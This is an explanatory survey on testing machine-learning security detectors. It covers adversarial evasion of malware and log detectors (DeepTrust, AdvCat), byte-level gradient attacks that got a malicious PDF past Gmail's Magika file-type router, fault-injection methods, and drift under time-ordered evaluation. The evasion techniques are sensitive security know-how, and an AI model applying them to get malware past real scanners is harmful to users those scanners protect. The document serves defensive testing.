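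A 2025 competition at the IEEE SaTML conference ranked Android malware detectors by how well they withstood attacks and changes in apps over time. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes its three tracks. One altered the extracted features, one altered the apps, and one tested the detectors on apps from later periods. Detectors had to keep their false-positive rate below 1%, so none could win by flagging every app. In the feature track, the attacker had unlimited queries, saw the confidence scores, and could change a limited number of the roughly 1.46 million yes-or-no features.

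DeepTrust, the winner, passes each app through several differently trained neural networks in sequence, and only one gives the final answer. It beat the runner-up by up to 266% when the organisers altered features and by up to 217% when they altered apps. These margins are relative, so a buyer cannot tell from them how many attacks get through. A result 266% higher is 3.66 times the runner-up's, which could mean 73% against 20% or 37% against 10%.

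These searches are now also part of training. The system in *REPLICANT* (2026) learns to modify malware, both to evade detectors and to harden them.

### Event logs and AdvCat

Intrusion detectors often work on event logs, where each entry belongs to a category such as "failed login". To see how a change affects the detector's score, a search program has to replace whole entries, because a category cannot be raised by 1% as a number can. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. In a sequence of ten entries with 30 possible values each, there are about 5 billion ways to change exactly five of them.

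In *AdvCat*, Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) designed a robustness test for such detectors that an outside assessor can run as a service. The vendor keeps the model and gives the assessor test samples with integers in place of category names. The assessor submits altered samples through an interface that returns the predicted class and its confidence. The assessor does not learn how the model works or what the customer's logs contain, which makes the method attractive for commercial products.

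AdvCat offers three searches. The most thorough is a greedy search. In each round, it tries every remaining entry together with those it has already selected and keeps the one that moves the result furthest. The second does the same for a random selection of entries. The third uses earlier attempts to estimate the value of changing each entry, and divides its queries between promising entries and ones it has rarely tried. For ten entries with 30 values each and five rounds, the published formulas give about 6,400 queries for the first search, 2,800 for the second if it tries three entries per round, and 300 for the third.

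Orsini and colleagues call their assessment provably accurate, but the proof allows the search to miss evasions. Let g be the lead in confidence that the correct answer still has after the greedy search, and g* the smallest lead that any permitted changes could leave. Their bound is

g ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) g*,

where γ depends on how smoothly the model's output changes. Suppose the best changes would eliminate the lead entirely, so g* = 0. With γ = 1, the bound guarantees only that the search reduces the lead to 0.37 or less, and with γ = 0.1 only to 0.90. The detector could still give the right answer in both cases.

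The researchers tested DeepLog, a neural network that learns normal sequences of log entries and predicts the next one. In its lenient mode, it accepts an entry as normal if it is among the nine most likely. They used two collections: HDFS, with logs from a data-processing system on more than 200 cloud machines, and events from a security company's intrusion-prevention product. The search could change up to five entries in a ten-entry window and had 60 seconds. The table gives DeepLog's accuracy in predicting the next entry in lenient mode:

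| Search | HDFS | Intrusion-prevention product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No changes | 99% | 95% |
| Full greedy | 0% | 0.2% |
| Random greedy | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Estimated value | 36% | 0.5% |

On HDFS, the search that needed the least computation left DeepLog with about a third of its accuracy, while the most thorough search reduced its accuracy to zero. The lighter search may still be good enough for comparing models, because when AdvCat tested fake-news classifiers on two collections, all three searches left the same classifier with the highest accuracy within each collection.

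HDFS also has labels for whole sessions. Before the attack, DeepLog in lenient mode detected 55% of abnormal sessions and flagged 0.13% of normal ones. After the full greedy search had altered 30% of the windows, it detected none of the abnormal sessions and flagged all of the normal ones. The diagnostic report lists the rise in false positives as 99%. This is a difference in percentage points, but other entries in the same table are relative increases, so the raw rates are a better guide for buyers.

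These results are weaker evidence of a real danger than they appear. Five changes replace half of a ten-entry window, so the model's failure to predict the next entry is unsurprising. The entries record events on a machine, so an attacker can change them only by acting differently or tampering with the log. The experiments did not check whether the attack would still work after such changes. To produce the false alarms, someone would have to alter the logs of harmless sessions. AdvCat measures how sensitive the model is to changes in its input, which is useful to know before buying the model, but it does not show that an intruder could go unnoticed.

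### Gmail's file-type router

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested real files on Gmail's malware detection system. Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail checks attachments in stages. It first looks for known signatures. If it finds none, file-type classifiers select a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, to examine the file. One of these classifiers, a neural network called Magika, does not judge whether a file is malicious, but if it misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

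Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rule-based tools, measured by F1 score, and that 11% more files went to specialised scanners as a result. Its developers had acknowledged that they had not designed it to withstand attacks.

Google had also published Magika as open-source software, with the same parameters as the production version. The researchers sent samples through Gmail and confirmed that the two versions behaved similarly. They therefore had full access to a model used in a live product, which outsiders rarely have. The Gmail team gave permission before the production test, and the researchers sent malware only to accounts they controlled.

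Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The search program used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected the classification, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. The researchers adapted this method from an attack on language models that two of them had helped to develop. They began with 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types Magika could recognise, and ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing five bytes in each file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them.

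They then restricted the changes to parts of a file that do not affect how it works, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. With 13 changed bytes, the attack evaded Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes it always succeeded. Keeping the files valid accounts for some of the increase from 5 to 13 bytes, but the mix of formats also changed. Thirteen bytes is about 0.8% of what Magika reads, though a far smaller share of a file of several megabytes. The researchers verified that the malicious function survived in the files used in their demonstration, but did not verify this for every file they altered.

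The 90% applies only to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. To test the whole pipeline, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, altered it to mislead Magika and the traditional file-type tools, and sent it as an attachment. Gmail delivered it to their second account. This shows that the attack can work end to end, but it is one example under favourable conditions. The researchers had to remove the file extension because Gmail's extension rules would otherwise have blocked the file or sent it straight to the PDF scanner. A file without an extension would not open normally on some recipients' computers, and some people would hesitate to open it. Nasr and colleagues also report no result for the same file without the changes aimed at Magika, so it is hard to tell how much Magika's mistake contributed to the delivery.

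They use the case to argue that researchers should look for real systems that contain machine-learning models and test whether attacking the model causes harm there. A test of Magika alone would have measured how often it identifies file types correctly, and Magika would have done well. Magika matters for security because of its place in Gmail, where a strong scanner is no help if the file never reaches it. Testing the whole system can also reveal protections that a test of the model would miss, such as the extension rules, which made the attack harder than the 90% figure suggests.

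### Which defences helped

The obvious remedy was to stop using the published parameters in production. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways to make the private model differ from the public one. In each case, they assumed the attacker could train substitute models on similar data and knew which defence Google was using, but not its secrets.

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain with a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Attacks prepared on several substitutes work almost as well as a direct attack |
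| Change the model's architecture | Lower success with one substitute | More varied substitutes increase success |
| Read different parts of the file | Much lower success with one substitute | Success exceeds 90% with enough substitutes, in tests of up to 4,096 |
| Train on altered files | Better resistance to small changes | Accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99% to 97% when training covers 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 |
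| Make the public model's gradients differ from the private model's | Lower success with one substitute | More substitutes increase success |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes, using 512 substitutes | Gives no protection if the attacker obtains the key and parameters |

The researchers chose the last defence, in which the program applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block of a file before passing it to the model. An attacker without the key cannot work out how changing a byte will alter the model's input. More rounds would hide more but would also make file types harder for the model to recognise. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

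The figure of 90% with 13 bytes comes from an attacker who had the production model's parameters, while the figure of 20% with 50 bytes comes from one who had only substitute models. Part of the improvement therefore comes from withholding the parameters. But when retraining was the only defence, attacks prepared on many substitutes were nearly as effective as direct attacks, so the encryption step probably accounts for much of the improvement.

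Fifty bytes is also not a safety margin. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors have no particular reason to change only a few bytes, since a program with 1,000 changed bytes is just as harmful if it still works. The byte count is mainly useful for comparing defences. An attacker who can make enough queries could still get past the new version, and enough random changes can also succeed. The researchers said they aimed to make the router strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part of the system.

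### Whether real attackers need these methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that finding a sample that evades a detector takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. He also asked why a company should prioritise these attacks when so many others already get past its detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders cannot query network intrusion detectors or obtain their gradients, and that there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade one. Attackers can succeed without gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites over 9,000 phishing sites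 that evaded a commercial detector, and attributes such tactics to knowledge of phishing.

Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option but consider Gmail an exception. To evade a specialised malware scanner, an attacker usually has to disguise what the malware does, which takes a lot of work. Misleading the router took a standard algorithm and changes to a few bytes, and the parameters were public. They also point out that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

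This is a good answer to the claim that such attacks are impractical, but it does not show that anyone has used one against Gmail. The objection is also stronger for a network detector that outsiders cannot query than for a product whose model anyone can download. For most products, it makes sense to begin with simple changes and a small query budget, because those attacks take the least effort. A full-access search is worth the effort when the parameters are public, or when a single misclassification can let a file bypass the scanner that would have caught it.

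## Fault-injection experiments

An intrusion detector can miss an undisguised attack because, for example, a server dropped a third of its log records or an administrator installed last year's model file. *Fault injection* tests for this kind of failure. The tester leaves the attacks and the harmless traffic unchanged, introduces an error into the running system, and records how the system responds.

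Security researchers also use "fault injection" to mean a method of attack. *SoK*, an introduction for beginners by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses the term to include the search for new ways to break the security of computer-controlled equipment. A paper about fault injection and security may therefore be about breaking into a device, not about whether a detector copes with missing logs.

### Comparing a faulty run with a clean one

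A campaign starts with a *reference run*, also called a golden run. The tester runs the system on fixed inputs without injecting any faults and stores every score, verdict and response time. If the output varies between identical runs, as it can with a language model, the tester needs several reference runs to learn how much variation is normal.

The tester then writes down the *fault model*, which specifies what errors to introduce, where, and how often. "Flip one random bit in the model's parameters before each run" is a fault model, and so is "drop 30% of the log records from one server". Next, the tester injects one fault, repeats the run on the same inputs and compares the two sets of outputs. Injecting only one fault per run lets the tester trace a difference to its cause.

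If the outputs match and arrive on time, the fault had no effect. In a crash, the module stops or reports an error. In a delay, the verdict is the same but arrives late, perhaps after the user has opened the file. In *silent corruption*, the output changes without a crash or warning, so operators have no reason to look for a problem.

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports that a single electromagnetic pulse fired at a small neural-network accelerator can silently corrupt the model. In some cases, the network then gave wrong answers until someone reloaded the model. The pulses could also damage a model that was loaded but idle, so checking the model file at start-up is not enough. One such fault could make a scanner give wrong verdicts until its next restart, which may be weeks away.

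Like other differential tests, comparing a faulty run with the reference run needs no labels, but it cannot reveal an attack that the detector misses in both. The tester should compare scores as well as verdicts. If the threshold is 0.9, a fault that lowers a file's score from 0.97 to 0.91 leaves the verdict unchanged, but it could affect another rule in the product that uses the score.

A result of "no effect" can also mean that the fault never reached the part under test. The older FARM scheme helps testers avoid this by having them list each campaign's faults, activations (the inputs that exercise the system), readouts and metrics. For example, a fault in the code that handles encrypted traffic needs encrypted traffic as its activation. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for injecting faults into simulated robots, checks in every run that the fault occurred. It produced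 valid evidence for 63 of 74 combinations of task, control program and fault type. Without such a check, a tester might have counted some of the other 11 as resistant to the fault.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) adapted FARM to monitors that watch an image classifier and cancel doubtful answers. They scored separately whether the monitor recognised unusual images and whether its interventions helped. A monitor that wrongly flags an ordinary image can still help if the classifier had got that image wrong. On 79 test datasets, the three monitors they examined were no more accurate than a random one. A security product with a fallback needs the same kind of test, because the fallback may contribute nothing.

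### Four places to put a fault

The simplest place to inject faults is the input data. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) presents a system that decides whether attacks on different AI agents belong to the same campaign. Its accuracy measure, AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking of pairs and 0.5 for guessing. Removing 30% of the recorded events at random lowered the AUC from 0.818 to 0.792, and removing 50% lowered it to 0.757. Blanking the timestamps had no effect, but only because the scoring formula gave time a weight of zero.

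A fault can also enter earlier, through the training data. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023) present FIUL-Data in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*. FIUL-Data has two *mutators*, programs that damage data in a planned way. One removes the training records in steps of 10% until only a tenth remain. The other removes only records of one chosen class, at the same rate. After each step, the researchers retrained two models and measured their errors on records kept out of training.

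The experiments used two sets of chemistry data, with 876 and 870 measurements of how long a compound takes to pass through a laboratory column. On the first set, the gradient-boosting model explained 80–82% of the variation regardless of how much training data was removed. The other model, a support vector regression, held steady until 60% of the data was removed, then fell to 74%. Removing a single class gave erratic results on this set, some of which may be due to chance because the test portion had only about 175 records.

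A security team could use the second mutator to remove ransomware samples step by step and see when the detector starts to miss ransomware. The team would have to avoid a weakness that Rahal and colleagues acknowledge in their data, where up to three compounds derive from the same original. A random split of such data, or of samples from malware families, can put near-copies in both the training and test portions, which may make a model look more resilient than it is.

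Faults in the model's parameters persist, so if a bit flips in a stored parameter, every later calculation with that parameter uses the wrong number. By contrast, a fault in a software operator (a step in the model's calculation, such as addition or multiplication) may affect only one verdict.

*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presents an early general tool for injecting faults into the operators of models built with TensorFlow, Google's software for building models. TensorFlow represents a model as a graph of operators that cannot be changed once it is complete. TensorFI therefore makes a copy of the graph in which any operator can corrupt its own output by flipping a bit, inserting a random value or setting everything to zero.

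The fault model assumes that a fault inside an operator affects only that operator's output and disappears if the operator runs again. It also assumes that the inputs, parameters and graph structure are correct, and that faults occur only while the model is in use, not during training. These assumptions reasonably describe a brief hardware error during a calculation. They exclude damaged model files and malformed log records, so a detector could do well in such a test and still fail on either.

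Chen and colleagues injected faults into 11 models, mostly image classifiers, with 10 inputs per model and 1,000 random injections per input. The 10,000 injections for each configuration took three to four hours on average. In a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence, flipping one bit in one operator per run caused silent corruption in less than 1% of cases. When they injected the same kind of fault into every type of operator in a single run, the rate rose to about 38%. A silent-corruption rate therefore means little without the fault model. The location of the fault also mattered. In one image classifier, faults in the operator that picks the final class changed the answer nearly every time, while many faults in additions and multiplications had no effect.

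Finally, testers can inject faults into the services around the model, such as the network, the log collector or the server that runs the model. They can delay or cut connections to these services without knowing anything about the model, so these are the easiest faults for a customer to try on a purchased product.

### How many injections are enough

A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 320 million parameter bits. Flipping each in turn would take 320 million runs for every input. *Statistical fault injection* tries a random sample instead. Let N be the number of possible faults, p the share of them that change the output, e the acceptable margin of error, and t a constant for the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%). With a sample of n different faults, the margin is

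e = t √( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ),

and solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²p(1 − p))).

The tester does not know p in advance and so uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With N = 320 million, a margin of 1% and 95% confidence, e²(N − 1) is about 32,000 and t²p(1 − p) is 0.9604. This gives a sample of about 9,600 injections, and a network ten times as large needs practically the same number.

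The 1% margin is the worst case, which occurs when the rate is near 50%. If only 0.2% of faults change the output, 9,600 injections are enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.09 percentage points. But this estimate covers the network as a whole, so an engineer who wants to know which layers and bit positions need protection has to sample each combination. Twenty layers of equal size and 32 bit positions make 640 groups of 500,000 bits. Each group needs about 9,400 injections, for a total of about 6 million.

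Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) argue in *TreeFI* that existing methods waste many of these injections because they ignore the value of the number whose bit they flip. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, for instance, bit 30 is the highest bit of the exponent. Flipping it turns 2 into 0 and 0 into 2, but turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The first two changes may disappear in later calculations, while the third will probably overwhelm the other values in the layer.

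TreeFI first records which values occur in each layer. For each bit position, it then splits the range of values into intervals within which a flip has a similar effect on the number. Each interval gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how far the flip moves the number. If W is the share of values that fall in the interval, the interval receives injections in proportion to

W √(r(1 − r)).

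Common intervals and uncertain ones therefore get more injections. If 90% of a layer's values have a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% have a score of 0.5, the second group receives 36% of the injections. To avoid exaggerating that group's importance, the program weights each interval's measured failure rate by W when it adds up the results.

Bires and colleagues could check the method on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for them to try every fault in their chosen set. They injected the faults into activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates for each input, and aimed for a margin of 1% at 99% confidence:

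| Method | Injections | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every fault | 9,437,184 | not given |
| Earlier one-shot sampling | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| Earlier iterative sampling | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI's average errors against the complete campaign were well within the target. Across five models, it needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections than the one-shot method. For faults in parameters, it needed on average 11.2 times fewer, because parameters vary less than activations and so the method has less to exploit.

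The savings depend on the risk score being a good estimate. TreeFI calculates it from the change in the number alone, without running the network. The researchers tested 88 combinations of the two settings that control the score, and 60 stayed within the 1% margin. Their recommended settings were among those 60, but nobody can check them against a complete campaign on larger networks.

The fault model is also narrow, covering only one-bit faults in a 32-bit number, each independent of all others. Bires and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware errors can affect several bits at once and follow patterns in time and space. They wanted to reduce the sampling effort for a given fault model, not to test whether the model is realistic, so a 1% margin does not help if the product's failures have other causes.

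### Real failures without a tool

To find out how far the tools match real failures, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories. They divided AI systems into six layers, listed the failures reported in each, and marked those that at least one of the tools they compared could reproduce. Their tables give these counts:

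| Layer | Failure types with a tool | Examples without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service that users call | 7 of 9 | Defective code, outdated model, wrong file path |
| Model design and training | 10 of 10 | None |
| Framework, such as TensorFlow | 2 of 6 | Misuse of functions, wrong configuration |
| Toolkit between framework and chip | 6 of 11 | Use of freed memory, failed installation |
| Platform that schedules the work | 5 of 11 | Memory leaks, wrong access rights |
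| Hardware and network | 6 of 10 | Out-of-memory errors, lost connection to a graphics processor |

That makes 36 of 57 types, though some, such as wrong configuration, appear in more than one layer. The tools were good at corrupting numerical values but poor at reproducing common operating mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning jobs in which running out of graphics memory caused 65% of the failures specific to deep learning. None of the hardware tools that Yu and colleagues compared could inject this fault.

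The counts don't measure how realistic an injected fault is. Yu and colleagues warn that software imitations of hardware faults may not represent the physical process. A missing tool doesn't always prevent a test, since a tester can reproduce an outdated model by copying an old file into place. The bigger risk is that a team tests only the faults its tool offers and overlooks others, such as an outdated model.

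### A campaign on an intrusion detector

Suppose a company wants to test an intrusion detector that sits in the path of its network traffic. The detector holds each new connection for up to 200 milliseconds while a separate model service scores it. One of the model's features is the number of failed logins on the target server in the past five minutes, which the detector counts from the server's log. The detector also checks connections against hand-written signatures. In the reference run, it blocks 190 of 200 scripted attacks and 20 of 20,000 harmless connections.

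The company must first decide whether the product should let traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when it has no verdict it can rely on. Failing closed made Ponte and colleagues' scanner flag far more harmless files, and on a network it turns every fault in the detector into an outage. The choice need not be the same for all traffic. Here the company lets ordinary connections through if the signatures find nothing, and blocks administrator access to the payroll server until scoring resumes. (A detector that only receives a copy of the traffic cannot block anything, so it always fails open.)

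The limits in this table are invented for the example. In a real test, the tester and the company should agree on the limits before the first run, because it is tempting to relax a limit after seeing the result.

| Fault | Expected response | Pass criterion | Open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop 30% of the server's log records | Notice gaps in the record numbers, warn, keep scoring | Warning within a minute; at least 180 attacks blocked; at most 40 harmless connections blocked | Open, with affected scores marked in the log |
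| Set the server's clock six minutes slow | Compare timestamps with arrival times, warn, use arrival times | Warning within a minute; at most two verdicts differ from the reference run | Open, with a warning |
| Remove the failed-login feature | Reject the incomplete input and rely on signatures | No verdict uses an invented value; signatures still block every attack they match | Open for ordinary traffic, closed for payroll administration |
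| Install last year's model file | Refuse the file and keep the current model | Same verdicts as in the reference run; the log names the rejected version | Neither while the current model runs; after a restart without a valid file, as for a timeout |
| Stop the model service from answering | Give up after 200 ms, apply the policy, warn | No connection waits over 250 ms; the log lists every unscored connection; scoring resumes within a minute of recovery | Open for ordinary traffic, closed for payroll administration |

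When dropping records, the tester should raise the loss rate in steps and repeat each step with different random selections, because a detector that works at one loss rate may fail at a higher one. For example, suppose a password-guessing attack causes 40 failed logins in five minutes and the detector needs about 20 to flag it. The detector still catches the attack with 30% of the records missing, because about 28 remain, but misses it with 60% missing, because only about 16 remain.

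*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) used this approach, keeping 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the events from each source. Evidence from other sources often made up for the losses, but when too little remained, no combination of sources was enough. Intruders, however, delete records selectively. The benchmark *APTInvestBench* (2026) includes a condition that removes the records pointing to the attack, and a matched control for comparing this with a general reduction in data. Using the same control here would show whether the detector depends on a few particular records.

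The clock fault can cause silent corruption because every record arrives and looks normal. If the server's clock is two minutes slow, the newest records appear to be two minutes old, and the five-minute window covers only the last three minutes of real events. The detector then counts about 24 of the 40 failed logins. If the clock is four minutes slow, it counts 8, and at five minutes or more it counts none. Testing with the clock one, two, four and six minutes slow would show where detection fails.

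Vendors' documentation may not give a tolerance to test against. Another *SoK* survey (2026), on how host-based intrusion detectors handle time, found no stated limit on clock error for one generation of research detectors, and no stated conditions under which their conclusions still hold when records are late or missing. Testers can use real data to choose realistic faults. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examined public log collections used to test such detectors. In one, 6.95% of the records were out of time order and gaps lasted up to 8.5 days.

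A missing feature is dangerous when the software replaces it with zero, because zero can also be a normal value. For example, a quiet server records zero failed logins. To detect the substitution, the tester has to inspect the model's input, since the verdict may look plausible.

An old model file may load without error if it takes the same features as the current one. Checking the file's version and hash would catch this. The Neural Compute Stick experiment shows why the detector also needs to be checked while it runs, for example by scoring a few stored samples every hour and comparing the results with the reference run.

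To test the timeout, the tester should try delays of 150 and 250 milliseconds and no response at all, because a slow service can still pass a simple check that it is running. Launching an attack during the fault is also useful, because an intruder who can overload the model service can get in under a fail-open policy or stop the company's work under a fail-closed one. Yu and colleagues recommend tools that inject several faults at once, since real failures often coincide. Sometimes the product cannot apply its policy because its own crash also crashes the computer, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

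### How much of this carries over to security products

Published fault-injection campaigns on security products seem to be rare. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none on a shipped detector, though vendors may run such tests without publishing them. The nearest examples are studies that remove log records or events and measure how well an analysis works with less data, which is useful for choosing faults. A buyer also needs to know whether the product warns anyone, falls back on its signatures or blocks traffic after a fault, but there is hardly any public evidence about this.

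The procedures from other fields should transfer well. A reference run, a check that the fault occurred and a calculated sample size make as much sense for a mail filter as for a robot. So does judging safety separately from success, as Tian and colleagues do. In 82 valid runs, their simulated robots completed the task but violated a safety rule. A detector could likewise label every attack correctly in its log but let the connections through before the verdicts arrived.

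The published failure rates are much less useful. Most come from experiments that flip random bits in image classifiers, while a security product may use another kind of model and fail mainly because of lost data or wrong configuration. Random faults also occur regardless of what the traffic contains. If an attacker can cause the fault, it will occur during the attack, so a model that is unavailable for only 0.1% of the year may be unavailable at that time.

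## Experiments under changed operating conditions

A detector can also fail because its operating conditions have changed, even when nothing is broken and nobody is trying to evade it. The model may be a year old, a customer may run software the vendor has never seen, or the network may carry twice its usual traffic. To test for this, engineers keep the product as it is, change one condition, and compare the results with those from before the change.

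*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a module was trained on and the data it now receives. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the samples come from a different source, but the share of each class stays the same. In domain shift, the shares change too. Temporal shift resembles covariate shift but is caused by malware changing over time. Testers need to know whether the share of attacks has changed, because it affects precision even if the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same.

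### Testing in time order

Researchers often tested malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled all their samples, divided them into ten parts, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. With samples from 2014 to 2016, a model could be trained on malware from 2016 and then tested on malware from 2014. The training data also included at least one variant of nearly every malware family, whereas a detector in use encounters families that did not exist when the vendor trained it.

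Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. The malicious and harmless samples in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise a file's age, for example from a system function that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users encounter.

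Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers used 10%. They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps. In the time-ordered tests, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

| Order of samples | Malware in training and test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
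| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By time | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| By time | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the tested apps are malware, the scores stay high even if the data are in time order. A program that flags every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. A test that strictly follows the first rule can therefore still hide nearly all of the decline.

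Putting samples in time order requires reliable dates, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the creation date of malware is generally unknown. Pendlebury and colleagues used a date stored inside each app, which matched the date of first submission to VirusTotal in the 25,000 cases they checked. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) object that attackers can easily change the stored date and that Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also keeps circulating, so testers cannot use its creation date to determine when users encountered it. Submission dates are also unreliable, since VirusTotal's dates for malware that Google Play published in 2023 matched the store's dates no more closely than random dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app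 appeared in the store.

### Summing up two years in one number

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues defined *area under time* (AUT). The tester divides the test period into N equal slots, usually months, and calculates a score f for each. AUT is the mean of the trapezoids between successive scores:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 has trapezoid areas of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which average to an AUT of 0.75. The AUT is also 0.75 for a detector that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 in the same steps, for one that stays at 0.75, and for one that scores 0.90 for three months and zero in the fourth. The last case gets the same result because the first and last months count half as much as the others. A buyer would treat these four detectors very differently, so the buyer needs the monthly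 scores as well.

AUT here summarises F1, so it also does not distinguish missed malware from false positives. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Missed malware fell from 5,689 apps to 2,689, but false positives rose from 274 to 4,160 (from about 0.4% to 6.4% of the harmless apps), a trade-off many companies would reject.

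AUT also depends on the collection and the split. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two Android collections that both follow the three rules. Over the same years, 2014 to 2018, every detector scored higher on the collection that counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it. The other collection required four. Chow and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may select malware that is easier to detect. They also warn of "temporal luck", where a split happens to fall at a favourable date. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with several starting dates.

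### Malware detectors over weeks and years

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files for *EMBER2024*, most of them Windows programs, that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees, on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. The model detected 94.5% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, so changes over those 12 weeks did little harm overall.

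The model did worse on 75 malware families that were absent from the training data and on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal had detected at first. Joyce and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks all malware above all harmless files. The model scored 0.997 on the full test set, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the initially undetected files. Part of the drop comes from the changed share of malware, which makes up half of the full test set but only about 1% of the set with new families and 2% of the set with initially undetected files. Random guessing would score 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02 on the three sets.

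Much longer gaps are the subject of *LAMDA*, a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *LAMDA*, trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014. They kept the last month of each year out of training for comparison. LightGBM's average results were:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
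| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The model eventually missed most of the malware, but it also produced fewer false positives. Users of such a product would have had fewer false alarms to complain about, so a vendor cannot rely on complaints to learn that a detector is out of date.

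F1 declined unevenly. It dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute the drops to strong shifts in the apps. But they also found too little malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards to keep the classes balanced. F1 falls when malware is scarcer even if the error rates stay the same, so the share of malware missed is safer evidence of the decline. For most years, Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, contrary to the third rule. At the error rates in the last row, about 97% of flagged apps would be malicious in a balanced collection, but only about 75% if malware made up 10% of apps.

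Monthly retraining does not necessarily stop the decline. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) present AURORA, a framework for evaluating detectors over time. They tested ten detectors on 224,965 Android apps, about 10% of which were malware. The detectors were first trained on apps from 2021, and the reported results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each detector received 400 new labels a month, yet the best average F1 was 43.5%.

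AURORA measures stability as the median of the slopes between every pair of months. In the four-month example above, the steadily falling series has a slope of −10 percentage points a month and the rising one +10, although their AUT is the same. Every detector in the experiment lost F1, at rates from 0.81 to 1.61 points a month. Even the slowest rate adds up to about 23 points over 30 months.

Five of the methods were also tested on older collections. On APIGraph, their performance hardly changed over time, and the best reached an F1 of 92.9%. The choice of collection therefore affected the results more than the choice of detector. The newer collection is the better guide for an app store's scanner because it uses store publication dates and a realistic share of malware, as Chow and colleagues recommend. However, it is only one collection, and all the detectors used the same kind of features.

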